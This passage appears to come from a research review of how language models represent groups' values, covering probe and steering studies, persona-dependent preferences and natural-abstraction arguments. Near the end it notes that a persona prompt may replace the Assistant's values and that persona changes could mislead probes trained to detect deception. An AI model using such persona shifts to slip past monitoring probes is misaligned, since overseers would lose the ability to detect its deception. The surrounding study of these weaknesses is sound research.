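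According to Papernotes, the researchers also amplified the second group's features by a factor of 5 to 25. This can show that a feature can change an answer, but the feature may have much less influence at its normal strength. When Robbani amplified the copied activations by a factor of five, the answers moved away from the second group's real views.

Researchers could test how much the probes in Jahanparast and colleagues' study learned about groups by comparing them with a probe trained on the same questions with no group in the prompt. If that probe did almost as well, most of the 52 to 66 per cent gain would come from knowledge of the questions. Repeating the comparison with surveys from other countries would also help, since Robbani's comparisons use only Pew's American data.

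Larger models may give different results. Robbani's models had 7 or 8 billion parameters, and Ball and colleagues' largest had 14 billion. Kozlowski and colleagues went up to 70 billion, but they studied how political personas relate concepts, not how they answer surveys. Outside researchers generally can't see the activations of the leading commercial models. Claude Fable 5.2 estimated the differences between American groups well in Bang and colleagues' tests on recent polls, so a small effect of identity in Mistral-7B is a poor guide to how much group information the newest models use.

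## Whether different personas share one mechanism for valuing things

On the shared-evaluator account, a model uses one mechanism to judge things good or bad, whichever persona is active. The most direct test so far used invented characters, including a sadist and a mathematician. It did not compare their preferences with those of any real group, so it shows how personas work in general, not how well a model represents groups such as Democrats or widows.

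### Describing a thing and valuing it

A model can represent an ice cream as cold, which is a description, or as good, which is an evaluation. The evaluation should change if the model starts playing someone who hates ice cream, while the description stays the same whichever character the model is playing.

A probe meant to detect how a model values a task may instead detect the task's topic. If a model always turns down requests to write scams, for example, a probe could predict this just by detecting the topic of fraud. *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models* (Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues, 2026) gives three tests that help distinguish the two. An evaluative direction in the activations should predict what the model prefers, a task's score along that direction should change when the model's preference changes, and pushing the activations along the direction should change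 what the model chooses.

### From choices to a preference direction

Gilg and colleagues collected 6,000 tasks, including real requests to chatbots, competition mathematics and harmful requests. They had two open models, Gemma-3-27B and Qwen-3.5-122B, choose which task to carry out from pairs of tasks. Without a persona prompt, the models chose as their default character, the Assistant.

From the choices they estimated a utility for each task, a number that is higher the more the model prefers it. The method assumes that a task's appeal varies from one choice to the next around an average $\mu$, with spread $\sigma$. The probability of choosing task $i$ over task $j$ is then

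$$P(i\succ j)=\Phi\left(\frac{\mu_i-\mu_j}{\sqrt{\sigma_i^2+\sigma_j^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. Two tasks with equal utilities each have a 50 per cent chance. If the difference in utility equals the square root, the preferred task has an 84 per cent chance.

The researchers then recorded the activations $x$ at the end of each task's text and trained a linear probe on 4,000 tasks:

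$$\hat\mu=w\cdot x+b$$

The weights $w$ define a direction, which the researchers call the preference vector. On new tasks, the probe's predictions correlated with the utilities at 0.87 for Gemma and 0.94 for Qwen. Both correlations stayed above 0.8 when they left a whole topic, such as coding, out of the training data.

One experiment tested whether the readings followed preferences by changing one sentence in a ten-sentence biography, so that the character was either fascinated or bored by a subject. In 36 of 40 comparisons on Gemma, the task matching that subject had the largest change in score out of 50 tasks.

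Another experiment paired 500 harmful requests with harmless ones on the same topics, each followed by a reply that complied. The harmful versions scored 4.52 lower than the harmless ones when Gemma was the Assistant, but 1.15 higher when it played an evil persona. A probe trained on a separate text-reading model still scored the harmful versions lower under the evil persona, so the wording alone probably did not cause the reversal. In Qwen, the gap shrank under the evil persona but did not reverse.

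### What carries over from one persona to another

For the main test, Gilg and colleagues gave Gemma six personas besides the Assistant: a mathematician, a power-hungry strategist, a contrarian, a slacker, an AI that believes it has an inner life, and the evil persona, who enjoys cruelty for its own sake. They estimated each persona's utilities from its own choices. Then they applied the Assistant's probe, unchanged, to Gemma's activations while it played each one.

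The evil persona's utilities had a correlation of −0.15 with the Assistant's, so it tended slightly to prefer what the Assistant avoided. Yet a probe trained on the Assistant made predictions that had a correlation of +0.24 with the evil persona's utilities. If the probe had learned only the Assistant's tastes, that correlation should have been close to −0.15. The probe's weights and the tasks were unchanged, so the activations must have shifted along the Assistant's direction towards what the evil persona likes. Across all 42 ways of training a probe on one of the seven personas and testing it on another, the probe predicted the test persona's utilities better than the training persona's utilities did.

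The Assistant's direction also affected the personas' choices. Gilg and colleagues raised the activations for one of two tasks along this direction and lowered them for the other. Swapping which task was raised and which was lowered changed the average chance that a persona would choose the first task from about 5 per cent to about 95 per cent. All six personas tested responded strongly.

The evil persona chose the harmless task when the researchers applied a positive push along the direction to that task. If the direction only made the model obey its persona prompt more closely, the persona should have chosen the harmful task wherever they pushed. When the personas talked freely, a positive push raised the evil persona's rated evilness from 3.1 to 4.9, while the Assistant's stayed at about 1, the lowest rating. The direction therefore seems to represent whatever the active persona favours,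 rather than evil or kindness.

#### Why the sharing is only partial

A correlation of 0.24 accounts for only about 6 per cent of the variation in the evil persona's preferences. The probes' predictions also strongly reflected the preferences of the persona they were trained on. In tests among the six prompted personas, a probe's predictions had an average correlation of 0.43 with the preferences of the persona Gemma was playing, but 0.67 with those of the persona the probe was trained on. For example, when a probe trained on the mathematician is applied to the slacker's activations, its scores will usually match the mathematician's preferences more closely than the slacker's.

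Part of this bias comes from training on one persona at a time. Training on four personas instead of one, with the number of training tasks held at 2,000, raised the average correlation on a new persona from 0.49 to 0.71.

Gilg and colleagues conclude that there is no clear set of preferences common to all of Gemma's personas. If every persona were a mask worn by one underlying agent with its own preferences, as some people picture it, the probes' errors should lean towards those preferences, most obviously the Assistant's, whichever personas are involved. But after allowing for the training persona and the test persona, the predictions resembled the mathematician's preferences slightly more than the Assistant's, and those of several other personas about as much as the Assistant's. Gemma's personas can thus share a way of marking things as good while differing in what they value. The test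 only looked for preferences resembling those of the seven personas, though, so it could have missed a common set unlike any of them.

The evidence for a shared mechanism is weaker in models other than Gemma and for characters that are trained into a model's parameters rather than prompted. When Gilg and colleagues trained a sadistic character into Qwen's parameters, the Assistant's probe correlated at −0.10 with the sadist's preferences, and the sadist's probe correlated at +0.05 with the Assistant's. Yet in Llama-3.1-8B, a probe trained on the ordinary model did transfer to eleven characters that other researchers had trained into the parameters. Steering moved Qwen's choices by only 6 percentage points, compared with 94 for Gemma, although this was a pilot with only ten pairs of tasks. Gilg and colleagues suggest that smaller models may compress preferences into a shared space that larger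 ones don't need.

Even in Gemma, removing the direction left 98 to 99 per cent of choices unchanged, so other directions must carry enough information for the model to choose without it.

A small side experiment used personas closer to real groups. The researchers told the models they were Democrats or Republicans and tested them on political statements based on OpinionQA, which AI judges had sorted by party. In Qwen, the set of statements that the probe scored higher switched when the party changed. In Gemma, the probe's scores for the two sets differed greatly under the Democratic prompt but hardly at all under the Republican one. The experiment used two brief party descriptions and did not compare the probe's scores with survey percentages.

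### Whether the direction means "good" or "yes"

A shared direction could simply track the model's answer rather than be a mechanism for valuing things. In *A Unified Representation Underlying the Judgment of Large Language Models*, Lu, Song and Wang (2025) asked Qwen2.5-14B whether it supported or opposed statements such as "Abortion should be a legal option." They identified the direction along which the model's activations varied most, and a statement's position on it had a correlation of 0.89 with the model's answer.

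The researchers also found a direction for whether simple claims about the alphabet are true. Such claims ranked almost identically along the two directions, with a correlation of 0.995. When the researchers pushed the model towards a wrong answer, it argued that "ice" comes before "house" because "i" comes before "h". They found similar directions in all eight models they tested. They named the direction the Valence-Assent Axis because it covers both what is good and what the model accepts as true.

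The axis is better described as "endorsed by the current character" than as "good" or "yes". It could represent little more than an approaching "yes", which all personas might share because they all have to accept and reject things. Gilg and colleagues' probe also separated true statements from false ones, so it may have detected something similar. But their model was choosing between tasks, not agreeing with statements. When they pushed the Assistant hard in the positive direction, it turned down some work as beneath it, whereas a model that simply said yes to everything would have accepted that work.

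That reading also fits a result in *Linear representations in language models can change dramatically over a conversation* (2026). Researchers replayed role-play conversations, one of them about chakras, to a Gemma model. A direction in the model's representations that had marked factual answers as factual came to mark them as non-factual on questions related to the conversation, but it hardly changed on unrelated questions.

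### Directions for particular values

A single scale of endorsement doesn't show how a model represents the reasons for endorsing something. A churchgoer and a civil servant might both approve of a law, one out of respect for tradition and the other out of concern for fairness. The shared-dimensions account depends on whether such values have stable relations to one another inside a model.

The psychologist Shalom Schwartz arranged basic human values in a circle. Neighbours such as benevolence (care for people close to you) and universalism (concern for everyone) support each other. Values on opposite sides, such as self-direction and conformity, pull against each other. Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Geometry*, used a version with 20 values spaced 18 degrees apart. If two values are $k$ steps apart, their directions in a model should have a similarity of

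$$T=\cos(18^\circ\times k)$$

This is 0.95 for neighbours, 0 for values a quarter of the way round and −1 for opposites.

The researchers extracted a direction for each value from questions with two answers, one expressing the value and one neutral. They then compared the similarities between directions with the theory. The table shows the rank correlations for Qwen3.5-9B.

| How they obtained the directions | Base model | Post-trained model |
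| --- | --- | --- |
| Differences between sparse autoencoder features | 0.51 | 0.33 |
| Differences between average activations | 0.46 | 0.24 |
| Raw activations | 0.22 | 0.13 |
| Optimising a direction to produce the desired answers | 0.11 | 0.06 |

The optimised directions steered the model towards the target value about as well as the others but showed no reliable sign of the circle. Successful steering is therefore poor evidence that a direction reflects how a model organises values. The circle was also weaker after post-training, and most people use post-trained models.

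Abootorabi and colleagues then steered the model towards one value at a time and measured how often it chose answers expressing each of the other 19. With the first two methods and two similar ones, steering raised compatible values and lowered opposed ones. With optimised directions, the effects on other values were close to unpredictable. The researchers had subtracted the average effect of each steering direction and the average gain of each affected value, so a "lowered" value may have risen, but by less than expected.

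A correlation of 0.51 is a moderate match. It held when the researchers reworded all the questions and answers, so it doesn't depend on particular phrases. But texts about benevolence and universalism are similar in meaning, and a model could place them close together for that reason, without representing that the same people tend to hold both values. The study did not use personas, so it doesn't show whether a model keeps this arrangement when it answers as members of different groups.

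#### Moral foundations

Moral foundations theory, from psychology, divides moral concerns into care, fairness, loyalty, authority and sanctity. Conservatives tend to give the last three more weight than liberals do. If a model had a direction for each foundation, it could represent both groups by weighting the same five directions differently.

Yu, Yi and colleagues (2026), in *Tracing Moral Foundations in Large Language Models*, looked for such directions in seven base models and their post-trained versions. They built each direction from about 200 short scenarios, then tested it on Reddit posts that people had labelled by foundation. All five directions separated the relevant posts from the rest in every base model, though often weakly. Post-training changed these existing directions differently in each model family. In Llama-3.1-8B it made care much more distinct, while in Qwen2.5-7B it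 made all five foundations less distinct.

Steering the models along a direction changed their answers to a moral questionnaire in proportion to the steering strength in 68 of 70 cases. It also shifted their answers about Schwartz's values and their own political ideology, in line with the known link between conservatism and loyalty, authority and sanctity. The shift in political answers is some evidence for shared dimensions, because the direction was built from moral scenarios alone.

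Yu and colleagues' results show that the models can tell five moral categories apart. Because they chose the categories in advance, the results don't show that morality naturally divides into five. They therefore go further than the evidence when they take the results as support for the view that morality has several basic dimensions, over the rival view that it all comes down to harm.

A model can also recognise a value without acting on it. Zhang, Kang and colleagues (2026), in *BACH-V*, trained probes on abstract descriptions of ten values, including curiosity and patriotism, in six open models. The probes also detected these values in stories that never named them, such as one about children deciphering an old diary. Steering along a probe's direction changed the models' decisions, but not their judgement of whether an abstract description was about the value. The materials may partly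 explain this difference, because the researchers left out stories on which a model's judgement was already firm, and a description that spells out a value is hard to misjudge.

### Steering towards countries without naming them

If groups differ only in their positions on shared scales, researchers should be able to move a model towards a country's views without using what it has learned about that country. Dang, Kieu and Masud (2026) tried this in *Scenario-based Probing and Steering Cultural Values in Large Language Models*, using the two dimensions of the Inglehart–Welzel map. The map is a reasonable place to start because its two dimensions explain 71 per cent of cross-cultural variation, according to Inglehart, as quoted in *Measuring the Machine* (2026).

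Dang and colleagues turned survey questions into 600 dilemmas. In one, a company plans to replace religious holidays with elective ones, and the model has to support or oppose the plan. For each dimension, they computed a direction by averaging the difference in activations between the two choices over half the dilemmas, none of which mentioned a country. They then used these directions to steer three small models, with 3 or 4 billion parameters, towards Denmark, India, Mexico and Vietnam.

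The models moved across the map, and came closest to the countries' real positions when the researchers combined steering with a prompt about the country. But steering along one dimension also moved a model along the other, by 72 to 81 per cent as much. The researchers point out that the dimensions are correlated among real countries too, but that correlation is 0.47, which leaves more than three-quarters of the variation on each dimension unexplained by the other. In the models, both directions traced nearly the same curve, so they behaved more like one dimension than two. This would make it hard to steer a model to the position of a society that is secular but preoccupied with survival.

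The design largely assumes the shared dimensions it seems to demonstrate. Dang and colleagues took the two scales from political science, built a direction for each, and chose the strength of the push that brought the model closest to each country's survey position. The information about each country therefore came from the survey and, in the best results, also from the prompt. The experiment shows that general directions are enough to move a model's answers some way towards a country's average, but it doesn't show that the model uses those directions when someone asks for a Vietnamese view. A stronger test would derive directions from the model's activations for some countries, without choosing the scales beforehand, and check whether a few of those directions predict its answers for the other countries.

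Research on cultural facts depends less on the choice of scales. In *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models*, Veselovsky, Argın and colleagues (2025) also found that naming a country changes a model's answers more than switching language does. Asked in Japanese what colour a pumpkin is, GPT-4o answered "orange", but it answered "green" when the question specified Japan. In Gemma2-9B, they found preliminary evidence for a single direction that moves answers towards the culture of whichever language the prompt is in. The direction seems to make answers local, with the prompt's language determining the place. This resembles a shared evaluator whose output depends on the persona, but the tests covered facts such as typical names and cities, not values.

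### The same values in different languages

If a model had a separate value system for each language, a direction built from Chinese text should be of little use in Arabic. Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Same Values, Different Languages?* with 12 values promoted in China, including patriotism, the rule of law and friendliness. They wrote dilemmas based on reports in the *People's Daily*, translated them into five languages and gave them to four models.

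Answers to the same dilemmas depended on the language. Mistral-7B's average support for the 12 values was 63.6 in Chinese and 91.4 in Russian. Yet directions calculated from the Chinese dilemmas raised support in all five other languages. Xu and colleagues describe this as partial sharing between languages. The models seem to share directions for these values across languages but start from different positions along them in each language.

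However, the directions may not be specific to the 12 values. In every dilemma, one option upholds the value and the other puts short-term or personal gain first, so a general direction for choosing the decent option would raise all the scores, in any language, without representing anything distinctively Chinese.

Sharing between languages can also be uneven. *Exploring Multilingual Concepts of Human Values in Large Language Models* (2024) covered seven kinds of values in 16 languages. It found that value directions were inconsistent across languages and that transfer went only one way between languages with a lot of training text and those with little.

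## What the evidence implies about one value concept or many

One model can answer as a Democrat, a Republican or a retired widow, so it is tempting to conclude that it contains a set of values for each of them. Written out, the argument is:

1. When asked, a language model gives different answers for different groups, and some of those answers match what the groups say in surveys.
2. It could not do this unless its parameters contained information about how the groups differ.
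3. Therefore, the model stores a separate value concept for each group.

Premise 1 is true of some models and some groups. Claude Fable 5.2 estimated the differences between American groups well in Bang and colleagues' tests, but changing the whole identity in the prompt barely affected the answers of the small model that Robbani studied.

Premise 2 is mostly right too, but some of the information can come from the prompt, as it did when Abels and colleagues described people's values to a model. The stored information also may not match the group's actual values. The model that overstated Russian disapproval of sex between unmarried adults by 43 points must have stored something about Russia, but what it stored was closer to a stereotype.

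Even if both premises are true, the conclusion doesn't follow unless a separate concept for each group is the only way, or at least the most likely way, to store the differences. A pocket calculator gives the right answer to millions of multiplications without storing the answers, because it works each one out from the digits. Similarly, a model could compute many distributions from a few stored quantities, so Argyle and colleagues' view that GPT-3 draws on many distributions doesn't supply the missing premise.

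Language models sometimes use one mechanism for many viewpoints. *One mechanism for many mental spaces* (2026) tested sentences in which a flower's colour depends on the context, such as "Alice believes the flower is green" and "yesterday the flower was blue". It found a small set of directions in the activations that controlled the colour in a hypothetical situation, and the same directions, unchanged, also controlled the colour in Alice's belief and in the past. Four directions were enough in all three model families. The experiment shows how a model can select information by context. It doesn't show how a model stores that information, because the prompt supplied the colours, whereas a group's values usually have to come from the model's parameters.

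Poor imitation also doesn't imply that a model has a single value concept, because a model can store differences between groups that hardly show in its answers. Robbani's model, for example, arranged groups roughly as surveys do but made little use of that arrangement when answering.

### Storing 60 groups in a table or on five dimensions

A model that stored only the average answer of each of OpinionQA's 60 groups to each of its 1,498 questions would have to store 89,880 numbers (60 × 1,498).

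On the shared-dimensions account, the model could instead store each group's position on, say, five dimensions, and how strongly each dimension affects the answer to each question. It would calculate group $g$'s answer to question $q$ as

$$\hat a_{gq}=\sum_{k=1}^{5}u_{gk}\,v_{qk}$$

Here $u_{gk}$ is the group's position on dimension $k$, and $v_{qk}$ is that dimension's effect on the question. Five dimensions require 5 × 60 = 300 numbers for the groups and 5 × 1,498 = 7,490 for the questions. The total of 7,790 is less than 9 per cent of the full table.

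One of the five dimensions can represent what the groups have in common, with every group at position 1. Suppose support for a tax on the rich averages 60 out of 100. Each step towards economic equality adds 15 points, and each step towards religious tradition subtracts 5. If churchgoing Democrats are at 0.8 on equality and 1 on tradition, and the other two dimensions don't matter here, the model can predict their support as 60 + 12 − 5 = 67 without a separate entry for them on this question.

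The table and the five dimensions could give almost the same answers because opinions are related. A group's view of taxes helps to predict its view of welfare, so a few dimensions can capture much of the table. If what the dimensions miss is no larger than the survey's random error, no comparison on these groups and questions can show which method a model uses.

A shortage of examples is a better reason than a shortage of space to expect a model to use a compact method. Space would not force it to, because a model with 7 billion parameters has about 78,000 for every number in the full table. Examples are scarcer. Seven attributes with five possible values each produce 78,125 complete combinations, and their average answers to the same questions would fill a table of 117 million numbers. The training text can contain very little about most of these combinations. A single round of even a large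 American survey panel includes only about 30 Black Republicans.

The effects of different traits on people's real opinions roughly add together, so adding them gives an estimate of a combined group's views. Rennard and Xypolopoulos (2026), in *Large language models simulate intersectional synthetic identities*, examined 15 rounds of Pew surveys, using every combination of up to three traits with at least 20 respondents. Black Republicans' answers differed from the national average by roughly the Black difference plus the Republican difference. In the typical pair of traits, each trait kept about 95 per cent of its separate effect.

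A model could therefore assign a position to each of the 35 trait values in the example and add the positions for any combination. This would take 175 numbers to cover all 78,125 combinations, plus the numbers for the questions. The finding comes from multiple-choice questions asked in one country between 2017 and 2021, and it concerns the percentages of groups giving each answer. Predicting what a particular Black Republican thinks may still require more than addition.

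### What each account predicts

The four accounts can be told apart by what happens beyond the groups and questions that a model already handles well:

| Account | A group the model has never met | Transfer between groups | Damage to one group's representation |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Single concept | Gets nearly the same answers as everyone else | What researchers learn from one group works for all, apart from small differences | Hurts all groups, because they share the concept |
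| Separate concepts | Needs a new entry | Little or none | Hurts only that group |
| Shared dimensions | Gets good answers once the model has its position | Strong, because all groups use the same dimensions | Losing a position hurts one group, while losing a dimension hurts many |
| Shared evaluator | Gets good verdicts if the prompt makes its outlook clear | A direction that marks one persona's likes also marks another's | Damage to the evaluator disrupts every persona |

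### Groups and combinations a model has rarely met

Suh and colleagues trained models on survey answers, and the training helped almost as much with age groups it did not cover, including people over 65. If the training had only added a separate entry for each group in its data, it should not have helped with those groups. But the models could already have had a separate concept for older people and learned only how to turn it into percentages.

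Unusual combinations of traits are a better test because a model has seen less text about them. *Evaluating Large Language Model Biases in Persona-Steered Generation* (2024) reported that models were 9.7 per cent less steerable towards personas whose traits don't usually go together, such as a liberal who wants more military spending. The researchers suspected the models were overgeneralising from the demographic label.

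Rennard and Xypolopoulos tested combinations much more thoroughly, with eight models including GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. They measured how far a trait moves a group's answers from the population's. For example, 34 per cent of Americans worried a lot about paying their bills, compared with 12 per cent of those earning at least $100,000. GPT-4o-mini moved high earners' answers in the right direction but about two and a half times too far. On a question about job worries, it gave the same answers for Hispanic people as for the whole population, although 23 per cent of real Hispanic respondents would have had to change their answers to match those answers.

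For each pair of traits, the researchers checked whether the combined group's difference from the population looked more like the sum of the two separate differences or like the better-matching one alone. Random error can make a single trait win even when both matter, so they also calculated how often the sum would win if the two effects simply added up:

| Source of the answers | Sum of both traits matched better | Expected if the effects simply added up |
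| --- | --- | --- |
| Real groups | 44.4% | 49.3% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 9.3% | 29.7% |

The effects of two traits came close to simple addition in real groups but not in GPT-4o-mini. A related test compared the errors of all eight models. In 75 to 82 per cent of cases, the error for a pair of traits resembled the error for one trait more than the sum of both errors. For GPT-4o-mini, the expected figure was about 40 per cent if it used both traits and 84 per cent if it used only one.

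A weakness of this second test is that it adds two errors together, which counts twice any mistakes a model makes for every group. The comparison in the table avoids this problem, but the researchers report it only for GPT-4o-mini. Telling models to combine both identities or to reason step by step did not help in the two models they tested this way.

These results count against the simplest version of the shared-dimensions account, in which a model adds up the positions of a person's traits. They fit a version of the separate-concepts account quite well. A model with one concept for Black people and another for Republicans, but none for Black Republicans, might just use one of the two. The models were also bad at choosing which trait to keep. They kept the one with the larger real effect 53 to 58 per cent of the time, compared with 50 to 52 per cent by chance, and they tended to drop race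 and religion, the two strongest influences in the surveys.

However, a model could store both traits properly and fail to use one only when it answers. Suchecki and Florès found a sign of this in their simulated Europeans. When they withheld the fact that most influenced a model's answers, the second most influential fact took its place on 13 of 15 questions. The model had already been able to use that second fact, but the stronger one had limited its effect.

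Robbani's map of groups places pairs such as young Democrats and older Republicans roughly as surveys do. But young and old Democrats agree on a lot, so party alone could produce much of that match, and the map doesn't settle whether models store both traits.

The map also has two features that fit the shared-dimensions account poorly. First, with the usual way of reading activations, distances were meaningful only between groups defined by the same kinds of traits. In Mistral-7B, young Democrats could be compared with older Republicans but not with Asian Hindus. If all groups shared the same dimensions, they could all be placed on one map. Second, the positions were rough. Of the five groups closest to a given group in the model, only 35 to 48 per cent were among its five closest in the surveys, about twice what chance would give. Robbani's attempt to improve predictions by using information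 from neighbouring groups failed.

A more direct test would record a model's activations for "Black", "Republican" and "Black Republican" at each layer. If the activations for "Black Republican" are close to the sum of the other two in early layers but later resemble only one of them, the model represents both traits and loses one before it answers. If they never resemble the sum, that counts more heavily against the shared-dimensions account.

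### Transfer from one group to another

The best evidence of transfer comes from invented characters. Gilg and colleagues' probe for the Assistant's preferences partly predicted an evil persona's choices, though the transfer was far from complete. The shared-evaluator account predicts some transfer of this kind. The separate-concepts account gives no reason to expect it, and neither does the single-concept account, because enjoying cruelty is not a minor variation on wanting to help.

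Tam's party direction fits the shared-dimensions account better. Pushing Llama 3.1 8B's activations in either direction along a single line often produced left-leaning or right-leaning text, so the model doesn't seem to need wholly separate machinery for each party. But two parties are a very easy case, because any two groups can sit at opposite ends of a line. The result would be stronger evidence if the same direction also placed libertarians, socialists and Christian democrats correctly.

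### Damage to part of a model

Researchers can also switch off parts of a model and see which groups it then handles worse. Yamamoto, Kumon and colleagues (2025) did this with neurons, the individual units inside a model's layers, in *Neuron-Level Analysis of Cultural Understanding in Large Language Models*. They used questions about food, work and sport in 16 countries to find neurons that helped with many cultures and others that mainly helped with one. They excluded neurons that mattered for simple reading exercises containing country names, to avoid picking ones that only respond to a name.

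The neurons that helped with many cultures made up less than 1 per cent of the total. The table shows how one model, Gemma-3-12B, scored after the researchers silenced these neurons or the same number of random ones.

| Test | Intact model | Shared culture neurons silenced | Random neurons silenced | Guessing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Everyday cultural knowledge | 64.2 | 37.9 | 63.6 | 25.0 |
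| Etiquette | 58.5 | 52.0 | 57.6 | 33.3 |
| Values in the World Values Survey | 64.1 | 58.5 | 64.0 | 49.9 |
| General common sense | 79.7 | 75.1 | 79.2 | 20.0 |

The damage affected all cultures, as expected under the single-concept, shared-dimensions and shared-evaluator accounts, but the large loss was in everyday knowledge. The values score fell clearly more than it did with random neurons in only three of the six models, and it rose slightly in two others.

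Silencing the neurons for one culture mostly hurt performance on questions about that culture and related ones. With Mexico's neurons silenced, Mexico usually had the largest loss of the 16 countries, and Spain had the next largest on average. Yamamoto and colleagues had excluded neurons that mattered for several cultures, so some separation between countries was expected. The loss for Spain is more informative because it appeared despite this filter. If the model stored each country's information separately, there would be no reason to expect silencing Mexico's neurons to affect Spain in particular. The pattern was less clear for questions about etiquette, which are closer to values than questions about food are.

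Other studies found more separation. Namazifard and Galke's *Isolating Culture Neurons in Multilingual Large Language Models* (2025) looked for neurons that were active mainly on text from one of six cultures. They report that each culture has its own population of neurons, mostly in the upper layers, and that altering one population has little effect on the others. When Yamamoto and colleagues tried the same method on Gemma-3-12B, silencing the neurons made almost no difference to the model's answers. They suggest that these neurons may respond to typical wording instead of cultural knowledge. *Finding Culture-Sensitive Neurons in Vision-Language Models* (2025) studied models that also process images. It covered 25 cultural groups and found that removing one culture's neurons mainly hurt performance on that culture.

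Models therefore seem to store cultural facts partly together and partly separately for each culture, with some overlap between related cultures. The same may not be true of values. A model has to learn separately what people eat for breakfast in Mexico and in Iran, but it could describe both countries' views on divorce as positions on one scale. A better test of values would be to silence the features that Jahanparast and colleagues found for one American group, such as Protestants, and check whether the model's answers also get worse for Catholics, for atheists or for no other group.

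### The anthropologist comparison

An anthropologist can explain why one society regards revenge as a crime and another as a duty, while personally holding only one morality. A model might likewise know about many groups' values but have only one set of its own, which guides its actions. Post-trained models do have recognisable leanings when nobody names a group, such as the progressive answers on social tolerance that Bulté and Rigouts Terryn found.

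Comparing the model to an anthropologist assumes that the model has a perspective of its own, and it may not. An anthropologist has a morality before starting fieldwork and keeps it while describing someone else's. Prediction training gives a model no such starting point, and the Assistant, which comes later, is only one of many characters the model can portray.

Gilg and colleagues' results also fit the comparison poorly. An anthropologist who describes headhunting doesn't come to find it attractive, but when Gemma played the evil persona, its own evaluation of harmful requests seemed to change, not just its description of someone else's. The researchers also didn't find a clear set of preferences that all the personas shared.

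A privileged perspective could mean the one a model takes by default, or one that stays active under every persona. Post-trained models clearly have a default, but the evidence for a perspective that is always active is much weaker. The difference matters for safety because the Assistant's values might restrain any character the model plays if they were always active, whereas a prompt that replaces the Assistant may replace its values too if they are only a default. Gilg and colleagues warn that a change of persona could also mislead probes trained to detect behaviour such as deception.

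### Too many natural abstractions

The natural abstraction argument requires that developers be able to pick out the right concept inside a model, not just that the model know a lot about values. Wentworth doubts that values are a natural abstraction mainly because distant cultures differ so much.

The alignment researcher Charlie Steiner objects that there may be too many natural abstractions. People have many ways of describing one another, and several of the resulting concepts are called "human values". A model may learn something else if none of these concepts is natural, but if one is, nearly all of them may be, possibly with a continuous range in between. Developers would then have to choose their training examples more carefully and set a higher standard for what counts as a good result, because they could no longer rely almost entirely on the structure of the world to pick out the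 right concept.

An example from Wentworth's interview with AXRP helps Steiner's case. Asked about their favourite food, people say "kale salad", and Wentworth suspects they are thinking about how the answer makes them look rather than what they enjoy eating. What people say they want and what they enjoy both help predict behaviour, so a model has reason to learn both. Steiner's problem therefore exists even within a single group. A model might have separate concepts of what Republicans tell pollsters, how they spend their money, and what they would want after thinking it over.

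One reply is that some abstractions are more natural than others. A concept is more natural if more learners, especially efficient ones, favour it and if they represent it more simply. An AI would then mostly use the most natural concepts, so developers would not face a long list of equally good candidates.

The most natural concept of values may not be the one people want an AI to act on. What people say in surveys might be easier to learn than what they would want on reflection, because it appears directly in text. The person who made this reply suspected that the most natural concept is a compact summary of what underlies the ideal set of values, rather than that set. A critic answered that a model would then learn something other than the intended target, which was the original worry. Ranking concepts by naturalness may shorten the list of candidates, but it doesn't guarantee that the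 right one comes first.

### Which position an AI should act on

If models store a few shared dimensions and each group's position on them, part of Wentworth's argument still holds. Many learners could form the same concepts of economic equality or religious tradition even if groups disagree about them. In the interview, Wentworth argued that people care about high-level things, not quantum fields, so natural abstractions would greatly narrow what human values could be about. Rennard and Xypolopoulos's finding that the effects of real traits are nearly additive also suggests that opinion has a fairly simple structure for models to learn.

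But shared dimensions do not determine a position on them. Wentworth's case for relying on rough feedback depends on clear gaps between natural abstractions, and positions on a scale of religious tradition have no such gaps. If the people who give feedback are more secular than the population, the position that best matches their feedback will also be too secular, and the shared dimensions will not correct it.

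Averaging everyone's positions doesn't avoid the choice. Suppose one group is at −0.8 on religious tradition and another is at +0.6. If both groups count equally, the average is −0.1, slightly on the secular side. If the second group has three times as many people and every person counts equally, the average is +0.25, on the religious side. An AI deciding whether to keep a religious holiday could therefore reach opposite decisions depending on whether its developers counted groups or people. Either average might also be a view that hardly anyone holds.

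A more modest goal could avoid much of this disagreement. In the storage example, one of the five dimensions represented what all the groups have in common. An AI that had to complete a technical task without causing serious harm, and then shut down, might need little more than that common part. It would have to know that people object to poisoned rivers and burning houses, without having to take a side on religious holidays.

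The group studies leave open whether models have a single concept of what almost all people value, because they rely on opinion surveys, and pollsters rarely ask questions on which nearly everyone agrees. A test would need situations that Democrats, Republicans, Ghanaians and Swedes all judge the same way, and would check whether the model's internal evaluation of them stays the same when its persona changes. Gilg and colleagues' results with an evil persona suggest that the evaluation would change for some characters, but that persona enjoys cruelty for its own sake, and no group in these surveys resembles it.
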